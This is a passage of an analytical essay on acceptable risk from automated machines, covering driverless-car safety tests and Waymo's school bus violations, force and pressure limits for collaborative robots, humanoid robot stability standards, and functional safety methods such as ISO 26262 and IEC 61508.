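As a claim about liability, this only adds a condition. The law can allow a fleet because it saves lives and still hold the company liable for each negligent crash. But Koopman and Widen also want negligent driving to be extremely rare, whatever the total number of deaths. That conflicts with the first premise, because it could exclude a fleet that halved road deaths but sometimes ran red lights.

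A supporter of the net test can reply that negligence law was made for individuals, while a fleet does the driving of thousands of people. Among thousands of careful people, somebody will run a red light this week, so it would be fairer to compare how often the fleet and careful humans make such mistakes over the same distance. This reply works well for lapses, but less well when a company designs its cars to break the law because it considers this safe. Tesla, for example, had to recall cars that did not come to a complete stop at stop signs. Koopman and Widen say that companies that find traffic law too strict should lobby to change it.

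Koopman and Widen defend the net test against companies that leave crashes out of their count because another driver was to blame. Suppose other drivers run into the back of a company's robotaxis twice as often as into ordinary cars, perhaps because the robotaxis brake for no visible reason. The driver behind may be legally at fault every time, but the robotaxis still make the road more dangerous. They therefore want a fleet to do better than human drivers both in the crashes it causes and in total crashes.

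### Ten thousand schoolchildren

Koopman imagines that driverless cars replace all human drivers in the United States overnight, and that deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000 a year. But every victim is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. He expects hardly anyone would celebrate the 30,000 lives saved. He calls such patterns risk hot spots.

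The example is powerful partly because it also moves risk onto a vulnerable group. Human drivers killed 7,522 American pedestrians of all ages in 2022, so 10,000 deaths among children on foot would mean far more danger for them than they face now. To separate the pattern from that shift in risk, suppose instead that the 10,000 victims are a cross-section of the population and that one software fault causes all the deaths. Few people would accept another 30,000 deaths to get rid of the pattern, and they would tell the company to fix the fault instead.

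Deaths that follow a pattern probably have a common cause, which engineers may be able to remove at a reasonable cost. The objection is therefore a reason to also require companies to fix the faults they can identify. This requirement is consistent with the net test, because each fix further reduces total deaths.

The US vehicle regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), already seeks recalls for specific defects. Koopman and Widen think it would have to expand its approach dramatically to ban a vehicle for a poor overall crash rate. But Koopman points out that a fleet that drove like an average 18-year-old could make a city's roads more dangerous, even though it might have no particular defect to recall. A regulator therefore needs to look at both specific defects and the overall crash rate.

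Koopman also predicts, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, that people will judge each serious crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. This doesn't show that they would be right to judge that way, but supporters of the net test still have reason to care, because outrage at early cars could delay safer ones. In the earlier calculation, cars that were 90 percent safer would prevent 18,000 deaths a year, so a two-year delay would result in 36,000 deaths that those cars would have prevented. That is more than the 30,000 deaths that the early cars would have prevented if they never improved.

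### Engineering standards

Koopman and Widen also want developers to follow the industry's own safety standards, such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which American law does not require. Deaths are too rare to show early on whether a new fleet is safer, so regulators have to rely on predictions, which are more trustworthy if the engineers have looked for hazards systematically. This objection concerns the evidence for the second premise and does not dispute the first.

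Companies often object that standards stifle innovation. Koopman and Widen reply that these standards prescribe ways of analysing hazards and leave the choice of technology open. A stronger objection is that standards are only a means to safety, and it would be odd to ban a fleet with a long and excellent record because its makers had skipped one. But a safety record is evidence only about the software that produced it. Waymo's system had driven more than 160 million kilometres by July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), and an update the following month introduced a dangerous new behaviour.

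### The stopped school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped until the signals end. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator approached a school bus in Atlanta from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm.

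Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The August update changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended. After the update, some cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on because their software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo had already changed the software on all of them between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

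By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its school buses, an average of 1.5 a week. Austin ISD (2025) complained to Waymo that five of them came after the company had assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. In one case, a car drove on while a student was crossing the street. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. NHTSA asked the company whether it would do so in an email of 24 November, published as Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*.

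Waymo cars kept illegally passing school buses after the recall. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. By mid-January the district had counted 24, and it again asked Waymo to stay off the roads at those times, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Five more in roughly eight weeks, including the Christmas holidays, is a lower rate than before, so the update may have reduced the violations without ending them.

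The January incident had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

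NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026, as International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported. The regulator is examining whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents it has identified happened after 17 November 2025, though this may be less serious than it sounds, because the period after the fix is much longer than the two months before it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). A recall query can lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

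### A wrong without a collision

If the only test is total harm, these illegal school bus passings hardly matter. At an invented rate of one injured child per 10,000 passings, the 24 in Austin would be expected to cause 0.0024 injuries. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer defended the company by citing its overall record, which he said was 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. Waymo's safety board still decided on a recall after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses.

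If people have a right not to have risks imposed on them, as McCarthy and Hansson think, a car can wrong a child without touching her. But every car that drives past a pavement imposes a small risk on somebody, so this right alone doesn't explain what was special about passing the school buses. The stop signal lets children cross without judging the traffic, which many are too young to do. It works only if drivers obey it even when they see no child. Waymo said in its filing that the sensors for detecting people still worked while the cars passed. That probably made a collision less likely, but a child who steps out from behind a bus is relying on the cars to stay stopped.

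Whether Waymo was at fault is a separate matter. It did not intend its update to have this effect, and a fault that appears only after an update is not proof of negligence. The case against the company is stronger from late autumn, when it knew about the danger and the district had proposed a simple precaution. Waymo could have kept its cars away from bus stops for a few hours a day, much as Starship kept its robots away from the junction in Tallinn. It could argue that without its taxis some passengers would travel with drivers like those of the five other vehicles that passed the bus in January. But while a good overall record is a reason to let the taxis operate, it doesn't excuse the company from taking a simple precaution against a known danger.

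An Austin police officer noted that about 98 percent of people cited for passing a school bus that term did not receive a second citation. Comparing that figure with Waymo's record is unfair to Waymo, because a fleet meets stopped buses every day, much more often than most motorists do. A fair comparison would count violations per stopped bus encountered.

In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school, causing minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026). The car may have done nothing wrong, although an investigation has to establish whether it should have been going more slowly. The net test counts this collision but gives almost no weight to the school bus incidents, in which the cars clearly broke the law.

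Regulators have since acted on another pattern without waiting for injuries. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly entered construction zones, which the state called an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo counted 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). It recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles and stopped freeway trips nationwide. A second recall the same day covered cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled them to, and Waymo was still working on a remedy.

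## How hard a robot may touch a person

A driverless car should never touch a pedestrian, but a robot arm that shares a bench with a worker will probably bump into her eventually. Its makers therefore need a limit on how hard each contact may be. Unlike an accident rate, this limit doesn't depend on how often contacts happen. Engineers can also use a measuring device to check that the robot meets the limit before it starts work.

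### From fences to shared benches

Factories first protected workers by keeping them away from robots. On 25 January 1979, Robert Williams, aged 25, climbed into a storage rack at a Ford plant in Michigan to fetch parts by hand when the automated inventory system had a problem. A one-ton transfer vehicle was still running, and its arm crushed him from behind. No one found his body for half an hour, as Posch recounts in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026).

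A fence that cuts the robot's power when somebody opens it can prevent deaths, but only if people don't climb over it. Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, climbed over one in 1981, started the robot by accident and died when its arm crushed him. His colleagues did not know how to switch it off. In 1984, three weeks after taking a one-week robotics course, an American machine operator crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the back end of a robot crushed him.

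ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its first part is for robot manufacturers, and its second is for companies that combine a robot with tools and other equipment into a system. Over the past two decades, manufacturers have developed collaborative robots, light arms that can work without a fence because they have rounded edges and sensors. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) cites evidence that people and robots working together can finish a task in as little as half the time people need alone.

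*Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) explains that when a robot works without a fence, the remaining safety measures must either prevent collisions or keep their force and pressure below set limits. ISO's technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016) describes four ways to do this. The robot can stand still while a worker is in its area, or move only when the worker guides it by hand. Under speed and separation monitoring, it moves by itself but stops before the worker can reach it. Under power and force limiting, it may touch the worker, but only with force and pressure below the limits.

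### Stopping before contact

For speed and separation monitoring, a sensor such as a laser scanner watches the area around the robot. If somebody comes closer than a minimum distance, the robot stops. The distance has to cover all the ground that the person and the robot can cover before the robot is stationary:

distance = human speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot speed × reaction time + stopping distance.

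The reaction time is the delay before braking begins. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, list the safety settings of the UR10e, a collaborative arm. One of them limits the arm to 0.75 metres per second and makes it stop within 0.3 seconds and 0.3 metres. Suppose that a worker walks briskly towards it at 1.6 metres per second and that the scanner and controller need 0.1 seconds to react. The minimum distance is then

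1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.64 + 0.075 + 0.3 = about 1 metre.

A scanner at ankle height cannot detect a worker's outstretched arm, so a careful designer might add 0.8 metres to the basic distance for the arm and 0.1 metres for measurement errors. The largest part of the basic distance allows for the worker's own movement, and the designer can only assume how fast that will be. If the worker runs at 3 metres per second, the basic distance needs to be about 1.6 metres. With only 1 metre, the worker would reach the robot's arm while it was still moving.

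This method works well where people only occasionally walk past. It is of little use when a worker and the robot assemble the same part, because the robot would stand still whenever the worker came to the bench.

### Limits for each part of the body

Power and force limiting sets two limits for each contact, and the robot must stay within both. One is for the total force. The other is for the highest pressure at any point of the contact, because the same force does more damage through an edge than through a flat surface. If a robot presses on the back of a hand with 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, over two square centimetres, the pressure is 70 newtons per square centimetre. Through an edge of half a square centimetre, the same force produces a pressure of 280, which exceeds the limit of about 200.

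The table gives the limits from DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers. ISO/TS 15066 uses the same values. The limits apply to clamping, where the robot traps a part of the body and keeps pressing. Where the table lists two pressures, the limit depends on the exact spot.

| Body region | Force (N) | Peak pressure (N/cm²) |
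|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110–130 |
| Face | 65 | 110 |
| Neck | 150 | 140–210 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 160–210 |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 |
| Pelvis | 180 | 210 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 150 | 190–220 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 180–190 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190–300 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220–250 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 210–220 |

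Both limits double for a brief bump, after which the person can move away, but the head and face have no higher limit. DGUV wants designers to lay out the workplace so that the robot cannot touch a person's head. If designers cannot prevent clamping altogether, DGUV wants them to accept it only for the arms and hands.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes these limits unchanged in an annex to its second part, according to Zanella and colleagues. But it now uses "collaborative" only for an application, meaning a particular robot doing a particular task with a particular tool, and no longer for a robot by itself. The change responds to a common belief that a robot sold as collaborative is safe however its owner uses it.

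### Where the limits come from

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz with 100 healthy adults. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes how the researchers slowly pressed a small angular plunger against 29 points on the body. They recorded the pressure at which the sensation first turned into pain. According to DGUV, each limit is the third quartile of these pain thresholds. At that pressure, about three-quarters of the participants would already have felt some pain.

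The force limits have a weaker basis than the pressures from Mainz. DGUV's research institute derived the force limits from 180 publications and aimed to stay below the level at which even minor injuries begin. The doubling for brief bumps also comes from the literature. In *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) object that nobody had verified the existing limits in experiments on people. This is true of the force limits but not of the Mainz pressures.

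The Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg, where Behrens works, has since tested more than 100 people, using a pendulum for impacts and a pressing device for clamping. Behrens and Zimmermann consider the resulting limits promising replacements. But they warn that changing only the limits would give wrong results, because the instruments that test robots use springs to imitate the body's stiffness, and the stiffness values come from the same unverified literature.

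### A collision with a hand

A force limit does not tell a programmer how fast the robot may move. To work this out, ISO/TS 15066 treats the robot and the body part as two masses and the tissue between them as a spring. On impact, the robot slows down and the hand speeds up until both move at the same speed. At that moment the spring is at its most compressed, and it holds an energy of ½μv², where v is the speed at which they met and μ is their reduced mass, which depends on both masses:

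μ = (robot mass × hand mass) ÷ (robot mass + hand mass).

A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with a force F holds an energy of F² ÷ 2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F ÷ √(μ × k).

For a hand, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives a mass of 0.6 kilograms, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre (75,000 per metre) and the force limit of 140 newtons, which doubles to 280 for a bump. The moving parts of the UR10e weigh about 30 kilograms, and the specification counts half of this plus any load, so the unloaded arm counts as 15 kilograms. The reduced mass is then

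μ = (15 × 0.6) ÷ (15 + 0.6) = 0.577 kilograms,

and the permitted speed is

v = 280 ÷ √(0.577 × 75,000) = 280 ÷ 208 = 1.35 metres per second.

At that speed, the tissue compresses by just under four millimetres. If the hand is lying on a tabletop, it cannot move away, so it behaves like an immensely heavy object and the reduced mass rises to the robot's full 15 kilograms. The table shows the effect of this and adds the face, for which the same source gives a mass of 4.4 kilograms and the same stiffness.

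| Contact | Force limit | Reduced mass | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand free to move | 280 N | 0.58 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Hand against a table, first half-second | 280 N | 15 kg | 0.26 m/s |
| Hand against a table, afterwards | 140 N | 15 kg | 0.13 m/s |
| Face, head free to move | 65 N | 3.4 kg | 0.13 m/s |

At 0.13 metres per second, the arm needs almost eight seconds to travel one metre, and few factories would buy such a slow robot. Halving the arm's mass raises the permitted speed against a free hand only from 1.35 to 1.37 metres per second, because even the lighter arm is much heavier than the hand. Rearranging the bench so that the arm cannot trap a hand against anything would be better.

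Svarny and colleagues measured 2,250 collisions with three robots and found that a soft cover reduced the force of free impacts by about 40 percent. In some cases, a robot could move up to four times as fast as the formula allows and still stay within the force limits. But the formula can also allow speeds that are too high. Zanella and colleagues point out that an arm's effective mass depends on its posture and the direction of the impact, and in some postures it is greater than the value used in the specification.

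DGUV wants companies to measure the force and pressure of likely contacts at the actual workplace, and to measure again after changing the program or the tool. This is practical for an arm that repeats the same movements. If learned software generates a new path each time, engineers cannot list every contact in advance, so they need a speed limit low enough for the worst possible contact.

### What a pain limit assumes

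Setting the limit at the onset of pain assumes that a contact too weak to hurt is also too weak to injure. Zanella and colleagues regard this as a cautious assumption, and for a single bump to a healthy adult it probably is. It is less convincing for people who bruise easily or have lost sensation in their hands. The limits also ignore repetition, so a robot could bump the same wrist 200 times a shift without exceeding them.

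The participants in Mainz were healthy adults, and Behrens and Zimmermann deliberately describe people of working age because they are the most likely to work with these robots. Within this group, women feel pain at lower loads than men in some parts of the body, so the right limit depends partly on who works with the robot. DGUV's guide excludes household and service robots. In a kitchen, a robot arm moving at table height would hit an adult's hand but a small child's face, and none of these experiments included children.

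The limits cannot be used to decide how fast a robot may safely move a knife. Suppose a robot pushes a blade against a hand with only 10 newtons, a fourteenth of the force limit. If the edge is two centimetres long and a hundredth of a millimetre wide, the pressure is 5,000 newtons per square centimetre, about 25 times the limit for the back of the hand. Slowing the robot down would not make this acceptable, because a blade cuts the skin, whereas the pain experiments pressed on it with blunt objects.

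When Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots, which makes the UR10e, presented the specification in 2016, she said that even a "wimpy" robot needs a guard if it handles a knife, according to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016). This is a good reason to approve each application of a robot rather than the robot itself. But that approach is awkward for makers of general-purpose robots, who want to sell one machine for every task and cannot know what its owner will put in its hand.

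### Robots that fall over

Stopping an arm that is bolted to a bench removes most of the danger. The stopped arm can still trap a hand, so DGUV requires a way to free the person, such as a switch that releases the brakes. Stopping a humanoid robot on two legs does not remove most of the danger, because the robot needs power to stay upright.

Engineers distinguish several categories of stop, which Svarny and colleagues describe. In category 0, the robot loses power immediately and its joints brake as fast as they can. In category 1, it keeps power until it has stopped, and in category 2 it keeps power afterwards as well. A category 0 stop could bring a humanoid down on the person who pressed the emergency button. Category 2 avoids this as long as the motors and the balancing software still work, but a fault in one of them may be the reason for the stop. (Driverless cars have a related problem,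 because a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause a collision.)

Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, present the findings of a study group at IEEE, the engineers' professional association. The average humanoid in their survey is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms, and almost all models have hard shells. If the centre of mass of such a robot drops by 0.8 metres in a fall, it releases

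66 × 9.81 × 0.8 = about 520 joules.

In the spring model, the tissue of a hand may absorb about half a joule. A person under the robot would not absorb all 520 joules, but the difference is so large that neither padding nor slower walking would bring a fall within the contact limits. The study group lists pets, toddlers and elderly people among those a falling robot might trap.

The group, which had more than 60 members, called stability the critical bottleneck. Most existing standards were written for robots that are fixed in place or stay upright without active balancing, so they contain no agreed way to measure how well a robot balances or how it behaves when it falls. The group wants standards bodies to develop tests for both, along with a common classification of humanoids and guidance on how they interact with people.

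It also notes that robots meant to hold people, such as those that help somebody out of bed, go beyond the present standard for collaborative robots. To lift a person who weighs 60 kilograms, a robot must support about 590 newtons, or 295 on each of two arms, while the limit for lasting contact with the back is 210 newtons. Someone who needs help getting out of bed might accept firmer contact than a factory worker would from a passing arm, so this task probably needs its own limits.

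### Standards in progress

ISO is preparing a standard for robots that have to balance, ISO 25785-1, to fill a gap in existing standards. According to *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, a notice of the proposal from the British standards body BSI, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks created when they move around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance, and ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, does not apply to factories.

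ISO lists the new standard as a committee draft, an early stage when committee members comment on the text. It applies to robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels, but only in workplaces that keep the public out. A second part will cover integrating these robots into particular applications. In September 2025, Aaron Prather, who led the IEEE group, expected work on humanoid standards to take another 18 to 36 months (Oitzman, 2025, *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*), which would put publication between March 2027 and September 2028. Oitzman concluded that companies could not safely use humanoids alongside people before then.

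On 15 September 2026, the American company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid designed to work close to people. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) called it a milestone for the industry. The robot's sensors continuously scan for people. When somebody approaches, it moves out of the way, stands still or drops to its knees, according to Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026). Kneeling is a sensible engineering solution because a robot that is already close to the ground has less far to fall, so cutting its power should be much less dangerous.

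Kneeling takes time, however, so the robot has to begin while the person is still some way off. Suppose it needs two seconds to detect her and kneel, and could fall on anyone within 1.6 metres. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres in that time, so the robot must detect her at least 4.8 metres away, almost five times the basic distance for the UR10e. Detection must also be reliable, because the robot won't kneel for someone it misses, such as a person who steps out from behind a shelf. Agility says the robot relies on "proprietary AI algorithms" to monitor for people.

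In a home, a robot that knelt whenever somebody came within five metres would spend most of the day kneeling. The revision of ISO 13482, which was moving into final approval in May 2026, should help with robots in homes. But Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that the revision tells manufacturers to identify hazards and assess risks but lacks binding criteria and test methods for hazards that arise from the way people and robots react to each other. For example, a person may step back when the robot moves, and the robot then responds to the step.

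Lee doubts that manufacturers can solve the problem by restricting where a home robot works, because a robot that is safe only in standardised rooms with healthy adults is hardly a home robot. He also asks whose way of walking should count as normal, and points out that the working groups do not systematically represent older people, although they are often the intended users. He seems right to criticise the lack of common tests, since a manufacturer that assesses its own risks without them can easily choose favourable assumptions. Better representation would help the groups choose limits, but they would still lack measurements. Pressing on frail people or small children until it hurts would be hard to justify, so limits for the home will probably need a wide safety margin instead of new pain measurements like those made in Mainz.

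## How a risk limit becomes a design requirement

An engineer can check a contact limit by pressing a measuring device against the robot. Limits on the rate of accidents are harder to use. The European Union's indicative rate of one death in ten million hours applies to a whole automated vehicle in traffic, but the designer of its brake controller needs to know how often the controller may fail. Engineers derive this figure by working down from the vehicle to its parts, a discipline called functional safety. IEC 61508 sets out the general method, and ISO 26262 adapts it for cars.

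### From a malfunction to a safety goal

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, in which they go through each function and ask how it could go wrong. A list of guide words helps them be thorough. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, gives its customers a list that includes "no", "more", "less" and "late". Applied to a car's brakes, these words suggest no braking, braking so hard that the wheels lock, weak braking and delayed braking. Engineers then combine each malfunction with situations in which it could hurt somebody, such as city traffic or a wet motorway bend.

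They rate each combination in three ways, which Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* lists:

| Rating | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the injuries | S0, no injuries | S3, life-threatening or fatal |
| Exposure to the situation | E0, incredible | E4, high probability |
| Controllability by the driver | C0, controllable in general | C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable |

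A table in ISO 26262 converts the three classes into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to the strictest, D. If no class is zero, the table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, the manufacturer's ordinary quality management is enough. Losing all braking in city traffic scores S3, E4 and C3, so it is rated D.

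The engineers turn the result into a safety goal, for example that the car must not lose its brakes while moving. From this goal, they derive requirements for individual parts. The controller may have to detect a failed pedal sensor within a twentieth of a second and switch to a backup. Each requirement normally has the same level as the goal. Verification then proceeds from the parts up to the whole car. Testers deliberately disconnect a sensor or corrupt a message and check that the car still stops within the required distance.

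*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) gives an example in which the method works well. A lane-keeping assistant could turn the steering wheel too hard for even a driver with a firm grip to resist, so it needs a safety mechanism at level D. Engineers can provide one by limiting how strongly the assistant may steer. This limiter needs no cameras or model of the road, so it can be simple enough to check thoroughly. The car may still drift gently out of its lane, but the driver can easily correct that, and the manufacturer can show by road tests that it happens rarely enough, perhaps once in 1,000 hours.

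The paper describes how BMW developed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. The system works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Because such a system can't rely on the driver to correct a gentle drift, a simple limiter is no longer enough, and the parts that detect danger and react to it must meet much stricter requirements.

### The rates attached to the levels

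IEC 61508 has its own safety integrity levels (SILs), from 1 to 4, which correspond to rates of dangerous failure, meaning failure that leaves a safety function unable to do its job. For functions needed at most once a year, such as some emergency shutdowns, the standard limits the share of those occasions on which the function fails, and Pepperl+Fuchs lists these limits. For functions in frequent or continuous use, such as brakes, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour.

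| Level | Occasional use: at most one dangerous failure in | Frequent or continuous use: less than one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 demands | 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | 100 demands | 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 demands | 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 demands | 100 million hours |

ISO 26262 also sets targets for hourly failure rates, but only for random hardware failures. The targets are less than one failure in 10 million hours for levels B and C, and less than one in 100 million hours for level D.

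The aviation limit is stricter. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American guidance for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure should have an average probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour. "Catastrophic" means that several people die, usually because the aircraft is lost.

The FAA traces this number to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority put the chance of a severe accident at about one in a million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of such accidents. That left one in ten million hours for all system faults together. Adding up every possible fault was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic ones and gave each an equal share:

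1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The figure of 100 was a convenient assumption. An aircraft with 1,000 such faults, each just within its limit, could be lost to system faults as often as the authority had expected from all causes. The FAA keeps the number because aircraft designed with it have proved acceptably safe, but it also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable. And it doesn't accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

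The designers of a driverless shuttle could start from the European rate of one death in ten million hours and allot a tenth of it to brake failure. The brakes must then cause no more than one death in 100 million hours. If the designers cautiously assume that every dangerous brake failure kills someone, the brakes must fail dangerously no more than once in 100 million hours.

### Why an automotive level is not a calculated risk

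Analysts set an automotive level by choosing categories for severity, exposure and controllability, rather than deriving it from a risk limit. They choose by judgement, with some help from statistics, so two competent analysts may disagree about whether an ordinary driver could control a car that suddenly accelerates. If one chooses C2 for controllability and the other C3, the level changes from C to D and the hardware target changes by a factor of ten.

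The result also depends on how finely the analysts divide the situations. "Driving in town" has a high exposure, but "driving in town on a wet road past a school" has a lower one, so it may get a lower level even though a child at the school is in no less danger. The analysts have to decide on a sensible breadth for each situation.

Each rating covers the risk from one malfunction in one situation, which Braun and colleagues call event-level risk. They distinguish it from the aggregated risk from a system over time. A pedestrian is exposed to all of these events, so even a perfect set of ratings would not show how likely a particular pedestrian is to die. Treating events separately lets many teams divide up the work, but on an open road nobody can foresee all the events.

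Failure rates are easier to add up under IEC 61508 than under ISO 26262. As Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* explains, engineers add the failure rates of all the parts in a chain, and the total must stay within the limit. If 1,000 parts each fail once in 100 million hours, and any one of them can disable the brakes, the brakes fail once in 100,000 hours. Under ISO 26262's rule of inheritance, each part takes on the level of the safety goal, however many parts there are. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, point out that this is reasonable only if the design is fairly simple, as it was for most earlier car electronics. They doubt that designers can keep an automated driving system that simple.

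### Parts that break and designs that are wrong

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of ISO 26262 that covers hazard analysis, distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures. Random failures happen when parts break, such as when a solder joint cracks or a valve spring snaps. Nobody can predict which part will fail next, but the manufacturer can measure how often failures happen. If 10,000 valves run for 1,000 hours each and two stick, the rate is about one failure in five million hours. That rate should hold for other valves of the same make under similar conditions.

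Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design, manufacturing or maintenance. For example, a shuttle's brake controller might use a 32-bit counter to track the milliseconds since it was switched on. After 49.7 days the counter would reach its maximum and restart at zero, which could cause a fault that disables the brakes. If so, every controller left on will fail on the fiftieth day, but one restarted every night will never fail this way. A failure rate measured on shuttles that restart nightly would therefore be useless for predicting this failure in shuttles that stay on.

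All software failures are systematic, because programs don't wear out. The standards therefore address software mainly by requiring a rigorous development process. Developers review the requirements, follow coding rules, test the program's branches and have independent people check the work, and they must do more of this at higher levels. The FAA takes a similar approach to complex aircraft systems, which it says gives greater confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors.

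A software level thus describes how carefully people developed the program and is not a measured failure rate. Nobody has observed that a level D program fails less than once in 100 million hours. The approach has still worked well for software whose rules people wrote and can inspect, a category that excludes learned components.

ISO 26262 deals only with departures from the specification, so careful work does not help if the specification is wrong. Werling and colleagues give the example of an automated car that fails to slow down for potholes. If nobody specified that it must slow down, an analysis under the standard will not treat the failure as a malfunction.

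### Two brakes and one cause

The shuttle's brakes must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours, and no affordable brake may be that reliable. The usual solution is redundancy. The designers install two channels, each with its own sensor, controller and brake, and either channel can stop the shuttle alone. Suppose that each fails once in 100,000 hours and that an hourly self-test finds any failure, after which the shuttle stops for repair. If the failures are independent, the chance that both channels fail in the same hour is

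1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000,000.

Together, the two mediocre channels make the brakes 100 times more reliable than required. This depends partly on the self-test, because without it a channel could stay broken unnoticed. If a mechanic tests the channels only every 1,000 hours, each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing between tests, so both will fail in about one interval in 10,000. That is one loss of braking in ten million hours, ten times the limit.

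Independence matters even more, because a single cause can disable both channels. They may share a power supply, or water may get into both connectors. If both run the same program and start at the same moment, a counter that overflows after 49.7 days will stop them in the same millisecond. The table shows the effect of such shared causes when they account for a small share of each channel's failures and the hourly self-test is in place.

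| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail once in |
|---|---|
| None | 10 billion hours |
| 0.1 percent | 99 million hours |
| 1 percent | 10 million hours |
| 10 percent | 1 million hours |

If one failure in 1,000 has a common cause, the brakes already miss the requirement slightly. If one in 100 does, they miss it by a factor of ten, and almost all of the remaining risk comes from the common cause. A third identical channel would hardly help, because the same cause would probably disable it too. Separate power supplies and programs written by different teams would help more, although two teams working from the same faulty specification may still make the same mistake.

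IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the sixth part of IEC 61508, includes a method for estimating the effect of common causes of failure in hardware. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so failures with a shared cause must not be catastrophic, however small the product of their separate probabilities. Its list of possible common causes includes leaking fluids, small fires, sensors that supply several systems, and maintenance errors.

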